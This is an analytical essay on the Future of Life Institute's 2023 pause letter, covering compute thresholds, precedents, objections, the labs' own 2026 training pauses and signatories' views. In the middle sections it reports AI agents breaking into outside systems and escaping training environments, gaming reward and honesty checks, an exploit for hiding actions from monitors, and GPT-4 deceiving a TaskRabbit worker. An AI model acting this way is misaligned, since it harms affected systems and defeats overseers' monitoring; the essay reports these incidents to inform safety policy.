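The table shows what each rate would mean for GPT-4 if it had held for three and a half years.

| Improvement per year | Share of GPT-4's compute needed after 3.5 years | FLOP |
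|---|---|---|
| 2.8-fold | 1 in 38 | 5.5 × 10^23 |
| 4-fold | 1 in 128 | 1.6 × 10^23 |
| 6-fold | 1 in 530 | 4.0 × 10^22 |
| 10-fold | 1 in 3,200 | 6.6 × 10^21 |
| 60-fold | 1 in 1.7 million | 1.3 × 10^19 |

The last row is hard to believe. A single modern AI chip could perform that many calculations in less than a day, and nobody has publicly reported training a model as good as GPT-4 with so little compute. The 60-fold rate may describe how fast developers caught up with certain models over a short period, perhaps partly by learning from the outputs of stronger ones, but it cannot have held throughout for models at GPT-4's level. Bengio and colleagues give a range of twofold to sixfold, and even within that range, the estimated compute needed to match GPT-4 varies from one eleventh of the original amount to less than one five-hundredth.

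Efficiency also may not improve with time alone. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress from 2017 to 2023 to the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of neural network, to transformers, and to a better balance between a model's size and the amount of text used to train it. Both changes help more as compute grows. If that is right, part of the apparent improvement in algorithms happened because developers kept using more compute. A cap on compute would then slow the algorithmic progress that makes the cap less effective, so the line might become outdated more slowly than the table suggests. The evidence for this is partly extrapolated from smaller experiments.

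In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) treats efficiency gains as one of the hardest problems for governments that want to keep the option of a long halt, because such gains are almost impossible to reverse. Regulators would have to keep lowering the compute limit and monitor smaller and smaller groups of chips. If a single consumer graphics card were enough to train a dangerous model, the approach would probably fail. Barnett therefore thinks governments would also need to restrict some AI research to hold back progress for more than a few months. FLI asked for no such restriction, and any gains researchers made during its pause would have been ready to use when it ended, which is part of the worry about a compute overhang. For much the same reason, Yudkowsky wanted a ceiling that would fall over time.

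AI could speed up efficiency gains. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models a case in which AI systems do a growing share of AI research while compute and the number of human researchers stay fixed. Progress became self-accelerating in 49% of the simulations, ranging from 0% in the fifth with the slowest efficiency gains to 85% in the fifth with the fastest. The model leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments, which a strict limit would be meant to cause. The results therefore give reason to doubt that a compute line would hold, but they do not show that it would fail.

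Developers can also improve a model's answers by letting it run for longer, as they do with reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1. A limit on training compute doesn't cover this, because the extra compute is used after training. Barnett notes that regulators might still catch a model that needed a lot of compute to become dangerous in this way, because only large, already monitored data centres could supply enough.

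### The lines in later laws

Governments later adopted compute thresholds, but used them for a different purpose. According to Meyer, some members of the European Parliament working on the European Union's AI Act called FLI's letter "unnecessarily alarmist" but took some inspiration from it. In April 2023 they promised rules specifically for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind systems like ChatGPT. The Act sets a threshold at 10^25 FLOP. President Biden signed an executive order in October 2023 with a threshold at 10^26, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

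| Rule | Line | What happens above it | Is GPT-4 above it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, 2023 | GPT-4; no number | Training stops for at least six months | No, by definition |
| US executive order, 2023 | 10^26 FLOP | The developer reports its training plans and safety tests to the government | No, by a factor of nearly 5 |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10^25 FLOP | The law presumes a "systemic risk", and the developer must assess and reduce it | Yes, by a factor of about 2, on Epoch's estimate |

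Neither law forbids anyone to train a model. Misplacing the line is therefore much less serious, since the developer of a harmless model above it only has to do some paperwork and testing. A line meant to halt training, like FLI's, needs a much better justification. The US order also set a lower line, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, so its drafters evidently did not think one figure could cover every danger.

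A numerical compute threshold is clearer than a reference to GPT-4, a secretive company's product, but it also becomes outdated. The European Commission can change the AI Act's threshold without Parliament passing a new law. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel should review such limits regularly and lower them when a new model reaches a known level of performance with less compute. This is a practical way to combine compute with capability, but it depends on good tests.

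Developers' growing budgets create pressure to raise the threshold. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with a range of about 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. It concluded that regulators would have to either cope with a large number of models or raise the threshold. Efficiency gains, however, are a reason to lower it, so no single threshold can keep both the number of regulated models and the level of permitted capability constant.

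### How far models have gone past GPT-4

By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly known models, including GPT-4, that were probably trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, and another 22 that might have been. Epoch could estimate the compute for 25 of the 33, and 14 of those estimates are higher than GPT-4's. The 14 models came from seven companies: Anthropic, ByteDance, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu. FLI's "very small pool of actors" had therefore grown quickly, and two of the seven companies were Chinese. The largest estimate was 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, about 22 times GPT-4's, for Grok-3, which Musk's company xAI released in February 2025.

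More compute did not always bring a matching improvement. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 used about three times as much compute as GPT-4, but Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that its release in February 2025 was widely seen as disappointing. Capability still rose a long way through several routes. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of 166 in September 2026, against about 126 for GPT-4, on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score. OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 150, so 16 of the roughly 40 points were gained in about a year.

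Developers have therefore gone far past FLI's line on every reading that outsiders can check, but people have not lost control of their civilisation. FLI did not claim that GPT-4 was the last safe model before a catastrophe, and evidently it was not. The index measures how well AI systems do on tests, so it does not show how well people can control them. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 ran on models well beyond GPT-4.

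How much the outcome should reassure someone depends on what they expected. Suppose someone in 2023 put a 50% chance on a permanent loss of control by late 2026 if labs carried on. A sceptic who put the chance near zero gave the actual outcome about twice the probability, so the first person should now take the sceptic's view considerably more seriously. Someone who put the chance at 1% has learned almost nothing, because they and the sceptic both expected that things would probably be fine so far. The letter's claim is hard to test this way because FLI gave neither a probability nor a date.

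## Why six months, and what the pause was for

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) gave no date for the danger it described, but it asked labs to pause for "at least 6 months". It expected much of the work intended for the pause to take longer.

### How FLI expected the pause to work

The Future of Life Institute proposed in the letter that labs stop training and write audited safety protocols with independent experts while governments build new institutions. Labs would then resume training under the protocols.

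The Future of Life Institute never specified what would end the pause. It evidently expected development to continue, since it called the halt a pause and wanted protocols for developing advanced AI. Labs might resume after six months, or only once the protocols were ready. The letter's phrase "at least 6 months" suggests that readiness was the test and six months the minimum, but the institute's answers to critics described the request as a pause "for 6 months". If work on the protocols went slowly, a fixed term would let labs resume training before they were finished, while a readiness test might keep labs waiting for years.

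FLI didn't explain why it chose six months. By its own account, that was too short for rivals to catch up, but also too short to put the governance measures in place. FLI hoped that the labs would use the time to agree on how to proceed more safely, and that the pause would "help channel the political will" for the measures that would take longer. As a sign that this was already happening, it noted that UNESCO had used the letter to urge its member states to adopt AI ethics principles faster.

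Whether rivals can catch up in six months depends on how far behind they are. In 2023 OpenAI's nearest rival was about a year and a half behind in compute, so FLI's claim was reasonable. It would be much weaker now. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If Chinese labs kept up their pace, a six-month American pause would use up between half and all of that lead.

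Tegmark described his aims differently once the six months were over. Albergotti (2023), in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*, quotes him as saying that his "key goal" was to legitimise the worry, because people had been afraid of being called "Luddite scaremongers" if they voiced it. He counted US Senate hearings among the results. If publicity was the main purpose, the pause only had to be short enough for many people to support. But Tegmark gave this account after the labs had ignored the request, so he may have been describing the outcome as favourably as he could.

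Tegmark also reversed the order of the plan. In the letter, labs pause so that people can write safety standards, whereas in the interview, governments set the standards first. These "will cause there to be a pause", because a company has to wait until it can show that its system is safe. He compared this to how drug companies must convince the US Food and Drug Administration before selling a medicine. This version needs no fixed term, since each company waits until it has shown that its system is safe. But it gives no one extra time to write the standards, which was the original reason for pausing.

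Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who was spending the year at OpenAI, asked on his blog, "Why not six weeks or six years?" The best answer he heard came from a colleague who had signed the letter. Academics had started writing papers on ChatGPT's safety, and OpenAI had made them obsolete a few months later by releasing GPT-4. Aaronson joked that six months might not save civilisation but was just enough to get papers into conferences. The colleague's point was still serious, because outside experts cannot audit a system properly if a new one replaces it before they finish. Alexis Hunt, a commenter on the post, preferred 18 months, which she thought would give a government time to work out a response while still making it hurry.

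### What the plan assumed

A pause of about six months makes sense only to someone with a fairly gradual picture of the danger. That picture includes five assumptions:

1. Systems at GPT-4's level are safe enough to keep.
2. Danger grows in steps that people can see.
3. Audits can detect it.
4. People can correct their mistakes.
5. Institutions can catch up with the technology.

People who expected a sudden takeover rejected most of these and thought six months far too short.

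GPT-4 proved safe enough to keep, in that people used it for years without a catastrophe, but it was not harmless. In its answers to critics, FLI mentioned that GPT-4, when prompted, had tricked a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit into completing a test meant to keep out bots. FLI evidently thought society could deal with problems of this size while GPT-4 stayed in use.

The evidence that danger grows in visible steps is mixed. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company released the first model it treated as "High" capability in cybersecurity in February 2026, and on 1 September it rated Astra "Critical". OpenAI saw the increase before releasing Astra, as a gradualist would hope. But the two ratings came only about seven months apart, so a group that took six months to write protocols for the first level would barely have finished before a model reached the second.

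Misbehaviour also did not rise steadily with capability. OpenAI built tests, based on the Hugging Face attack, that tempted a model to break into surrounding systems instead of doing its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted this in 56% of the tests, while the more capable Astra never did. But OpenAI later held back Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it was not well enough aligned, so good behaviour in one model evidently does not guarantee it in the next. Tegmark did not seem to expect clear steps, since he told Albergotti that companies were driving towards a cliff in "thick fog", so nobody knew exactly where the edge was.

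Audits find many problems, and they often show how much earlier checks missed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes checks on its reinforcement learning environments, the automatically scored tasks on which it trains models. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing these environments faster than its systems could vet them. In April it froze all changes to them for about a month and flagged more than 10% of those in use for faults such as broken tasks and scoring that a model could cheat. Human reviewers had dismissed some of the automated monitors' warnings as false alarms. Anthropic also admitted that its wider security work had missed the evaluations run by outside partners, where Claude models broke into real computer systems.

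Outside auditors found gaps at OpenAI too. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, discovered an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. Even a good audit will miss something if people use it often enough. If an audit has a 90% chance of catching each dangerous model, the chance that it misses at least one out of ten is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A gradualist can accept such misses only if people can correct them afterwards.

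Developers can sometimes correct mistakes inside a lab. In February 2026 Anthropic noticed that a model in training, Mythos Preview, was writing notes to a "reviewer" whom nobody had mentioned, and adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward intended for honesty. The company discarded three days of training, went back to an earlier saved version and changed the tasks. Mistakes that reach the outside world are harder to correct, because deleting a model does not undo a break-in or recall a stolen copy. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, as part of a review begun after the Hugging Face attack.

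Whether institutions can catch up depends on how fast they move during the pause and afterwards. Suppose that AI advances by *a* units a year and institutions by *b*, with *a* larger than *b*, so that the gap between them grows by *a* − *b* a year. A pause of T years stops AI but not the institutions, and it postpones the day when the gap reaches any given size by

aT ÷ (a − b)

A six-month pause delays the widening of the gap between AI and institutions by a year if institutions move half as fast as AI, and by exactly six months if they don't move at all. Nobody can measure both on one scale, but the formula shows that the gap starts growing again after any pause unless institutions become permanently faster. That is presumably why FLI emphasized political will so much.

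Governments acted quickly in 2023 without a pause. Within about eight months of the letter, President Biden had signed his executive order on AI and the United Kingdom had set up an AI Safety Institute. Six months or so is therefore enough time for governments to start work on AI policy, but not enough to make that work last, since Biden's order ended with his presidency.

### Asilomar and the other precedents

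Aaronson also asked whether FLI's reasoning would have justified pausing almost any new technology, including the printing press and the aeroplane. FLI's precedents partly answer this question, because they are all cases in which people feared unusually grave harm. A footnote in the letter lists human cloning, changes to the human germline (genes that pass to later generations), gain-of-function research (which can make viruses more dangerous), and eugenics. In its answers to critics, FLI added the halt to some recombinant DNA experiments.

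| Case | What people stopped | How long | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Two kinds of experiment | About seven months, from July 1974 | Work resumed under safety rules |
| Eugenics | Forced sterilisation and similar policies | For good, though some countries continued into the 1970s | Nobody planned to resume |
| Human cloning | Attempts to produce a cloned baby | Since the late 1990s, through bans in many countries | No confirmed birth |
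| Germline modification | Pregnancies with edited embryos | No fixed term | The Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of edited twins in 2018 and went to prison |
| Gain-of-function research | Some bird flu experiments in 2012; new US funding for certain virus work in 2014 | About a year; about three years | Work resumed under closer review |

Most of these cases are poor models for a six-month pause. Eugenics was a set of policies that people came to regard as wrong, and the limits on cloning and germline changes have no end date. The cases do show that societies can refuse a technology for a long time. But few people stood to make a fortune from cloning humans, and no country feared losing global standing by not doing it.

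Gain-of-function research is a closer parallel. Flu researchers stopped work in January 2012 for a planned 60 days, but the pause lasted a year while governments and scientists worked out conditions for resuming. FLI asked AI labs to pause for "at least" six months, and a pause in 2023 might also have run much longer than that. Albergotti objected that regulation of gain-of-function research had not prevented a deadly lab leak, apparently meaning COVID-19, whose origin is still disputed. Tegmark replied that this was a reason for stronger rules.

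The recombinant DNA moratorium is the closest precedent, and it lasted about seven months, close to the six FLI wanted. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins, and joining DNA from animal viruses to other self-copying DNA. Other research could continue. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and replaced the moratorium with rules that matched containment to the estimated danger. FLI similarly wanted the confidence required before developing an AI system to increase with the stakes. Official US guidelines for recombinant DNA research followed in June 1976, almost two years after the moratorium began.

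Several differences made Berg's task easier. Most of the scientists worked at universities and relied on public money, which agencies could withdraw, whereas AI labs answer to investors. The biologists also had a good idea of how to make the work safer, by using sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside them. In 2023 nobody had comparable safeguards for AI that a conference could have adopted. The harms feared in Berg's time did not appear, and regulators soon relaxed the rules. This may mean that the rules worked or that the danger was always small, so Asilomar is better evidence that researchers will stop for a few months than that stopping prevented a disaster.

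### The case that a pause would backfire

In an online debate among researchers in September 2023, Nora Belrose of the research group EleutherAI argued that pausing AI would make a catastrophe more likely. Her argument was mainly about pauses longer than the one FLI proposed, but parts of it apply to a pause of any length.

Belrose first argued that researchers learn to align AI through trial and error. They try a method, see how the model behaves and make corrections. During a pause, they could test their ideas only on models no stronger than GPT-4, which she thought developers could already align fairly well. As evidence, she pointed to the years before GPT-3, when alignment researchers had no general-purpose models to study and, in her view, produced mostly useless theories.

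The comparison with the years before GPT-3 applies only weakly to a six-month halt. In 2023 researchers had only just got GPT-4 and would have had plenty to study without a successor. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued at around the same time that people could already learn a huge amount about alignment from existing models. Work at Anthropic in 2026 gives some support to both the comparison and Karnofsky's argument. The company trained one of its models on 80 environments that let it cheat, and in simulations the trained model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. GPT-4 could hardly have done this, so stronger models did teach researchers something new. But Anthropic already had the type of model it learned this from, and could have studied it during a pause on anything larger.

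Belrose's other main argument was about compute overhang. If governments stop large training runs but chips keep getting cheaper, developers can make a sudden jump when the pause ends. Researchers would then have less time to notice and correct problems, which she saw as the main source of danger. She estimated that the computing power one can buy for a given price doubles every 2.5 years, which means a 16-fold increase over ten years. Better algorithms would add to this. If they improve threefold a year, as in the estimate used earlier for GPT-4, the overhang after t years is

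2^(t/2.5) × 3^t

| Length of pause | Cheaper chips alone | Chips and algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.15-fold | 2-fold |
| 2 years | 1.7-fold | 16-fold |
| 5 years | 4-fold | 970-fold |

A twofold jump after six months would have been small compared with the 71-fold step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, even if companies had also built larger data centres during the pause. After a five-year pause, the jump could be enormous, although algorithms would probably improve more slowly if nobody could test them in large training runs. Governments could reduce the jump by lifting the limit gradually, but Belrose doubted that politicians would follow a careful schedule. Compute overhang is therefore a serious objection to a long pause that ends suddenly, but a minor one to the six-month pause FLI requested.

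She also expected a pause in some countries to push research into countries with weaker rules, and feared that a government strong enough to enforce a worldwide pause could become a permanent tyranny. A voluntary six-month halt would have carried little risk of tyranny. But Henry Kautz, another commenter on Aaronson's post, doubted that a government moratorium would end after six months. He predicted years of lost funding for AI research in the United States and Europe while China kept going.

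### Pausing on a condition instead of a date

Many people in the debate wanted labs to stop at a better moment. Some favoured a "surgical pause", in which the leading country waits until AI is about to become dangerous and then stops for almost as long as its lead allows. A country with a two-year lead would get nearly two years for safety work and stay ahead. But nobody may know when that moment has come or how large the lead is.

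Karnofsky would have gone much further than FLI if everyone had shared his views. He put the chance of a world run by misaligned AI at between 10% and 90% if developers built very advanced AI soon and continued roughly as they were. He wanted a global halt to larger models, to the hardware for training them and to some research on algorithms, perhaps for decades. But he was unsure about partial pauses. He thought a US law that stopped training beyond the current level until scientists could bound the risks would probably do good, and that executive orders that the next president might overturn would do harm.

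As a compromise, Karnofsky supported responsible scaling policies such as Anthropic's, in which companies promise to pause under certain conditions. People who disagreed about the size of the danger could still agree on conditions for stopping. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. Companies can weaken a conditional promise just when it would start to constrain them, and the approach suffered a setback in 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the new policy includes a public list of safety goals, which Anthropic says are not "hard commitments", and a risk report every three to six months.

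Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* tried to make such promises collective. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities, and whenever a model failed, its developer would stop work on it and on similar models. Other developers would hear of the result and stop similar work too. They would all investigate, add safeguards and resume only after meeting set safety thresholds. Alaga and Schuett cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that labs should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Their plan answers, in outline, Aaronson's question about when it would be safe to resume, but it leaves open where the thresholds should be. Setting them is the hardest part, because they could stop harmless work if too low or miss the danger if too high.

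David Manheim (2023), in *What's in a Pause?*, thought a moratorium would need even more governance. It would have to include many countries, a way to monitor development, and a body with the authority to ban models, approve them case by case or leave them alone. Each ban would last until safety experts agreed that systems of that type were safe enough. To force progress, he suggested that every country pass a law automatically banning new models larger than GPT-4 from 2025 unless an international regulator had reviewed them. He considered a voluntary six-month pause neither necessary for building governance nor sufficient to reduce the risk. He thought it might even help labs hide that they were still working and only delaying releases. But he credited FLI with making the idea of a pause more respectable, which is close to what Tegmark said he had wanted.

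### The labs' own pauses in 2026

Labs paused parts of their work three years after FLI asked them to. OpenAI explained its first halt in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* covers a second halt in September. Anthropic paused some of its reinforcement learning in the summer and delayed its next large training run in November.

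| Halt | Trigger | Length | Work done | Terms for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer: reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | The Hugging Face attack, and signs that Astra might be "Critical" in cybersecurity | Two weeks; the largest planned run waited until 28 August | Stronger isolation, wider monitoring | New safety and security requirements in place |
| Anthropic, summer: higher-risk training environments | Claude models' break-ins during cybersecurity tests | Several weeks; some environments stayed paused | An automatic detector for escape attempts | Detector running; manual review for some environments |
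| OpenAI, September: reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models | A model in training reached an outside chatbot | 11 days | AI agents attacked OpenAI's own defences to find flaws | Flaws fixed, no internet access during training |
| Anthropic, November: pre-training of its next model | No incident | At least six weeks | Better protection for model weights, alignment work | Satisfactory progress by January |

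These halts were far shorter than FLI's six months, and each company decided on its own when to stop and restart. Nobody wrote shared protocols during them. *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, written after the summer halts, describes them as substantial but nothing like the broader, longer pause that campaigners want.

The labs still got a good deal done. OpenAI's new monitoring aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. If staff cannot rule out a serious breach within another 30 minutes, they are expected to stop the activity. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. So a short halt can achieve something when engineers know roughly what to build. But most of this work was on security, and nobody can schedule a discovery about how to align AI in the same way. FLI wanted both security and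 alignment research.

OpenAI's second halt also shows that one round of repairs may achieve little. After the Hugging Face attack, the company cut many of its training systems' internet connections but kept some for purposes such as logging. In September a model got out anyway. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI's own test agents then found weaknesses in almost every service still connected. OpenAI has since patched the flaws and blocked all internet access during training. METR and Redwood have not verified its fixes for the separate weaknesses they found, so outsiders still have to take the company's word for some of the repairs, which FLI's audited protocols were supposed to prevent.

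The companies did coordinate to some extent, though they had not planned to. OpenAI's disclosure of the July attack prompted Anthropic to check its own records, where it found three incidents and then paused some work. This resembles Alaga and Schuett's scheme, with a public announcement in place of a formal warning. But on 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasted OpenAI with Anthropic, which had recently insisted that its safety measures were solid enough and that it did not need to slow down. Twelve days later, Anthropic revealed that it had paused higher-risk training for several weeks, presumably including when it gave those assurances.

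Anthropic's November delay is the closest to what FLI asked for, because it postpones the pre-training of a new and more capable model. It was also preventive, as Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports Amodei saying that no particular incident or concern prompted it. But UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) notes that smaller-scale research continues and will make up some of the lost time. Outsiders also cannot tell whether Anthropic would otherwise have been ready to start in November.

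UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help build its successors, so that each improvement does not immediately speed up the next. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. UNN also cites a METR study which found that Anthropic's models are improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. At that rate, a six-month pause today would hold back almost as much progress as a year-long pause without that help.

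## What the signatories believed

In the spring of 2023, Struckman and Kupiec, then students at MIT, asked some of the early signatories why they had signed. Hardly any expected the labs to pause at all. Their study is the main evidence on whether signatories shared FLI's fear of losing control of civilisation.

### A study of 37 signatories

Struckman and Kupiec emailed the first hundred signatories with public addresses and nearly every early signatory connected with MIT. They sent 143 emails and received contributions from 37 people, 21 of whom gave interviews. The interviewees came from five continents and included retired academics, law professors and chief executives. All of them approved the way the paper represents them.

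The paper was coursework and has not been peer reviewed. Signatories who answered the emails may differ from those who did not, and MIT is overrepresented. FLI had also invited the early signatories personally, while most of the tens of thousands who followed added their names unprompted and may have been more worried. Struckman and Kupiec seldom give counts. For example, they report that "a large majority" did not envision the apocalyptic scenario in parts of the letter, and they took that description of the scenario from one anonymous respondent. Even in a random sample of 37 people, a result of 70% would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. The study is therefore good evidence of why people signed, but weak evidence of how common each reason was.

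Some signatories disagreed with much of what they signed. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. An anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter. Benjamin Rosman, an AI researcher at the University of the Witwatersrand, was more typical. He weighed up the letter and found that it matched his beliefs "on average".

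They did agree that AI development was moving too fast, and none of them would have left it entirely to the free market. Some also liked the idea of a pause. Peter Reiner, who studies the ethics of neuroscience at the University of British Columbia, thought it would be wise to give everybody "a chance to breathe a bit".

Reiner also hoped that the letter would give companies "some cover" for being cautious, and he believed they had slowed down. Others wanted to pressure governments. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, told the students, "A thousand signatures won't make a difference. Regulators will." Joe Kwon, who works on making models behave as expected in unfamiliar situations, would have been happy with more public attention even if the moratorium failed. James Koppel, who worried most about extinction, also wanted attention for that danger.

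People could sign for any of these reasons without wanting the labs to stop. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, signed the letter, which asked companies to stop training larger models, but he did not want OpenAI or any other company "to stop doing what it's doing". He wanted outsiders to be able to examine a model's data and training.

### What worried them

The table groups the worries that Struckman and Kupiec recorded and shows which of them involve losing control of AI.

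| Worry | Example | Does it involve losing control of AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Models that nobody understands | Alessandro Saffiotti feared that people would let them affect human lives anyway | Yes |
| Careless engineering | Winfield was appalled by the idea of running a railway on "move fast and break things" | Partly |
| Misinformation and manipulation | Andrew Barto expected propagandists to use AI to manipulate politics | No |
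| Emotional attachment | Camilo Rojas thought a chatbot sold as a "coach" could gain too much influence over its user | No |
| Loss of trust | John Edwards feared that people would believe only what they heard face to face | No |
| Crime and war | Rosman expected criminals to fake kidnappings with cloned voices; Phillip Isola feared an arms race | No |
| Job losses | Samuel Tenka pointed out that AI need only be "good enough" to do much creative work | No |
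| Exploited workers | Winfield objected to low pay and a lack of psychological support for content moderators | No |
| Concentration of power | Reiner thought a few companies were close to being more powerful than the largest states | No |
| Environmental damage | Winfield thought it absurd to build ever more complex AI in a climate emergency | No |

Most interviewees mentioned jobs, and very few mentioned the environment. Struckman and Kupiec traced nearly all of these fears to the first row, because nobody knew how the models worked. Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, shared Russell's worry about machines that pursue a badly chosen objective. In Struckman and Kupiec's example, a program told to maximise its score in a racing game drives in circles collecting coins and never finishes the course.

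Many signatories accepted much of FLI's argument but not its conclusion. They agreed that developers did not understand their systems and that competition was making them hurry, but they expected this to lead to fraud, unemployment and political manipulation. Rosman came closer to FLI's conclusion. Programmers usually release something, see what goes wrong and revise it, but he thought there was a possible future with AI in which "you only have one shot".

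Vardi told the students that "doomsday is not upon us", but he would not say whether it was coming. MIT News quotes Wired's summary of the study, according to which relatively few signatories worried about AI as a "looming threat to humanity". They may still have seen a more distant threat, and FLI itself had written only that nonhuman minds "might eventually" replace people. The study therefore shows that most of these signatories were not preoccupied with a catastrophe, but not that they thought one impossible.

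Evidently, a signatory who mainly feared war or fraud could want rules as strict as one who feared extinction. Vardi, Isola and an anonymous respondent all raised the idea of regulating advanced AI as tightly as nuclear and biological weapons, though some were surer than others.

### Prominent signatories in their own words

Bengio was mainly worried about what people would do with AI. In *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, written soon after he signed, he explained that he probably would not have signed such a letter a year earlier. Machines could now pass for human in conversation, and he feared that people would use them to manipulate public opinion. He also expected more powerful tools to concentrate power in a few people, companies or countries. He wrote that it would be "technically wrong" to claim that GPT-4 would become autonomous. He thought the likely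 danger came from people who had bad intentions or did not realise what their actions would lead to.

He did not dismiss loss of control, since he saw no guarantee that nobody would build dangerous autonomous systems in the foreseeable future. But he thought such long-term risks were harder to predict and should be weighed by their probability, and he distanced himself from much of what longtermists had written. According to Mila, he said at FLI's press conference that six months was "not going to be enough" to find all the solutions, but that society had to start somewhere.

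Bengio soon became more worried. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes him giving, in 2023, a "twenty percent probability that it turns out catastrophic". The figure is not tied to a particular cause, so it is not an estimate of loss of control alone. Fortune (2024) listed him among leading scientists who wanted governments to act together before it was too late. By 2025 he supported a ban on developing superintelligence. BetaKit's *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call* also names Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, another signatory of the pause letter, among the ban's backers. Bengio's signature in March 2023 is therefore poor evidence of what he believed two years later.

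Russell had worried about loss of control for years and had described the danger in *Human Compatible*. The Future of Life Institute's *Policymaking in the Pause* quotes him on the same danger, saying that no country has an interest in anyone releasing "AI systems we cannot control", and that humanity has "everything to lose".

The psychologist Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of large language models, complained in the same document of "corporate irresponsibility", widespread adoption, a lack of regulation and a huge number of unknowns, none of which requires a system that outsmarts people. Peter Stone, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, wanted time to learn how people use and misuse existing models before anyone raced to build the next. Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, mentioned an existential threat, but he attributed that warning to the companies building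 the systems. FLI chose these quotations to support its case, so they may not be typical.

Musk's fear was closer to a sudden takeover. Fortune (2023) reported that he had compared the coming impact of AI to an asteroid and warned that it might "go Terminator". It also reported that, by his own account, he founded xAI partly to prevent the extinction of mankind. If he meant this, he took the danger as a reason to build powerful AI himself, nearly the opposite of what he had asked other labs to do.

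Harari's best-known worry was about a much more gradual change. Struckman and Kupiec quote a 2017 essay in which he predicted a "useless class" of unemployed and unemployable people. This is close to what FLI meant by minds that "obsolete" us. In 2023 Harari also co-wrote a New York Times opinion piece that cited a survey of AI researchers, and FLI soon used the same survey.

### What AI researchers in general thought

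AI Impacts, the research group behind that survey, describes it in *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). In the summer of 2022, the group contacted about 4,271 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine-learning conferences, and received 738 responses, some of them partial, for a response rate of 17%.

AI Impacts asked respondents to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% probability among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median probability for the worst outcome was 5% and the mean was 14%. About 48% of respondents gave it at least 10%, and 25% gave it no chance.

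When the Future of Life Institute (FLI) cited this result in *Policymaking in the Pause*, it combined the wording of two questions by defining "extremely bad" as "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". That phrase comes from a separate question, which AI Impacts asked only some respondents and which did not ask them to assume such machines would exist. FLI's description of the respondents as "leading AI experts" was also generous, since anyone who had published at either conference in 2021 was eligible.

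Another group answered a question much closer to the letter's, about the probability that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause extinction or similar disempowerment. Their median was 10%, while the group asked about AI causing the same result by any route gave a median of 5%. No one could consistently hold both estimates, because one route cannot be more likely than all routes together. AI Impacts suggests that the two groups may have differed by chance, or that naming a cause made the outcome easier to imagine. Only about 150 people answered each question, so neither figure is precise.

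The survey also asked about Russell's argument that a capable system with slightly wrong goals would protect itself and acquire resources. Some 58% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. But only 27% thought it more valuable to work on than other AI problems at the time, and 40% thought it less valuable. Most respondents also did not expect a sudden jump in ability. The median estimate was a 10% chance that machines would become vastly better than people at all professions within two years of matching them, and a 60% chance within thirty.

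AI Impacts has since repeated the survey twice. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* covers the 2023 edition, which drew respondents from six publication venues, and the group published the 2024 edition in September 2026.

| Survey taken | People analysed | Response rate | Median chance of extinction or similar | Share giving the worst outcome at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
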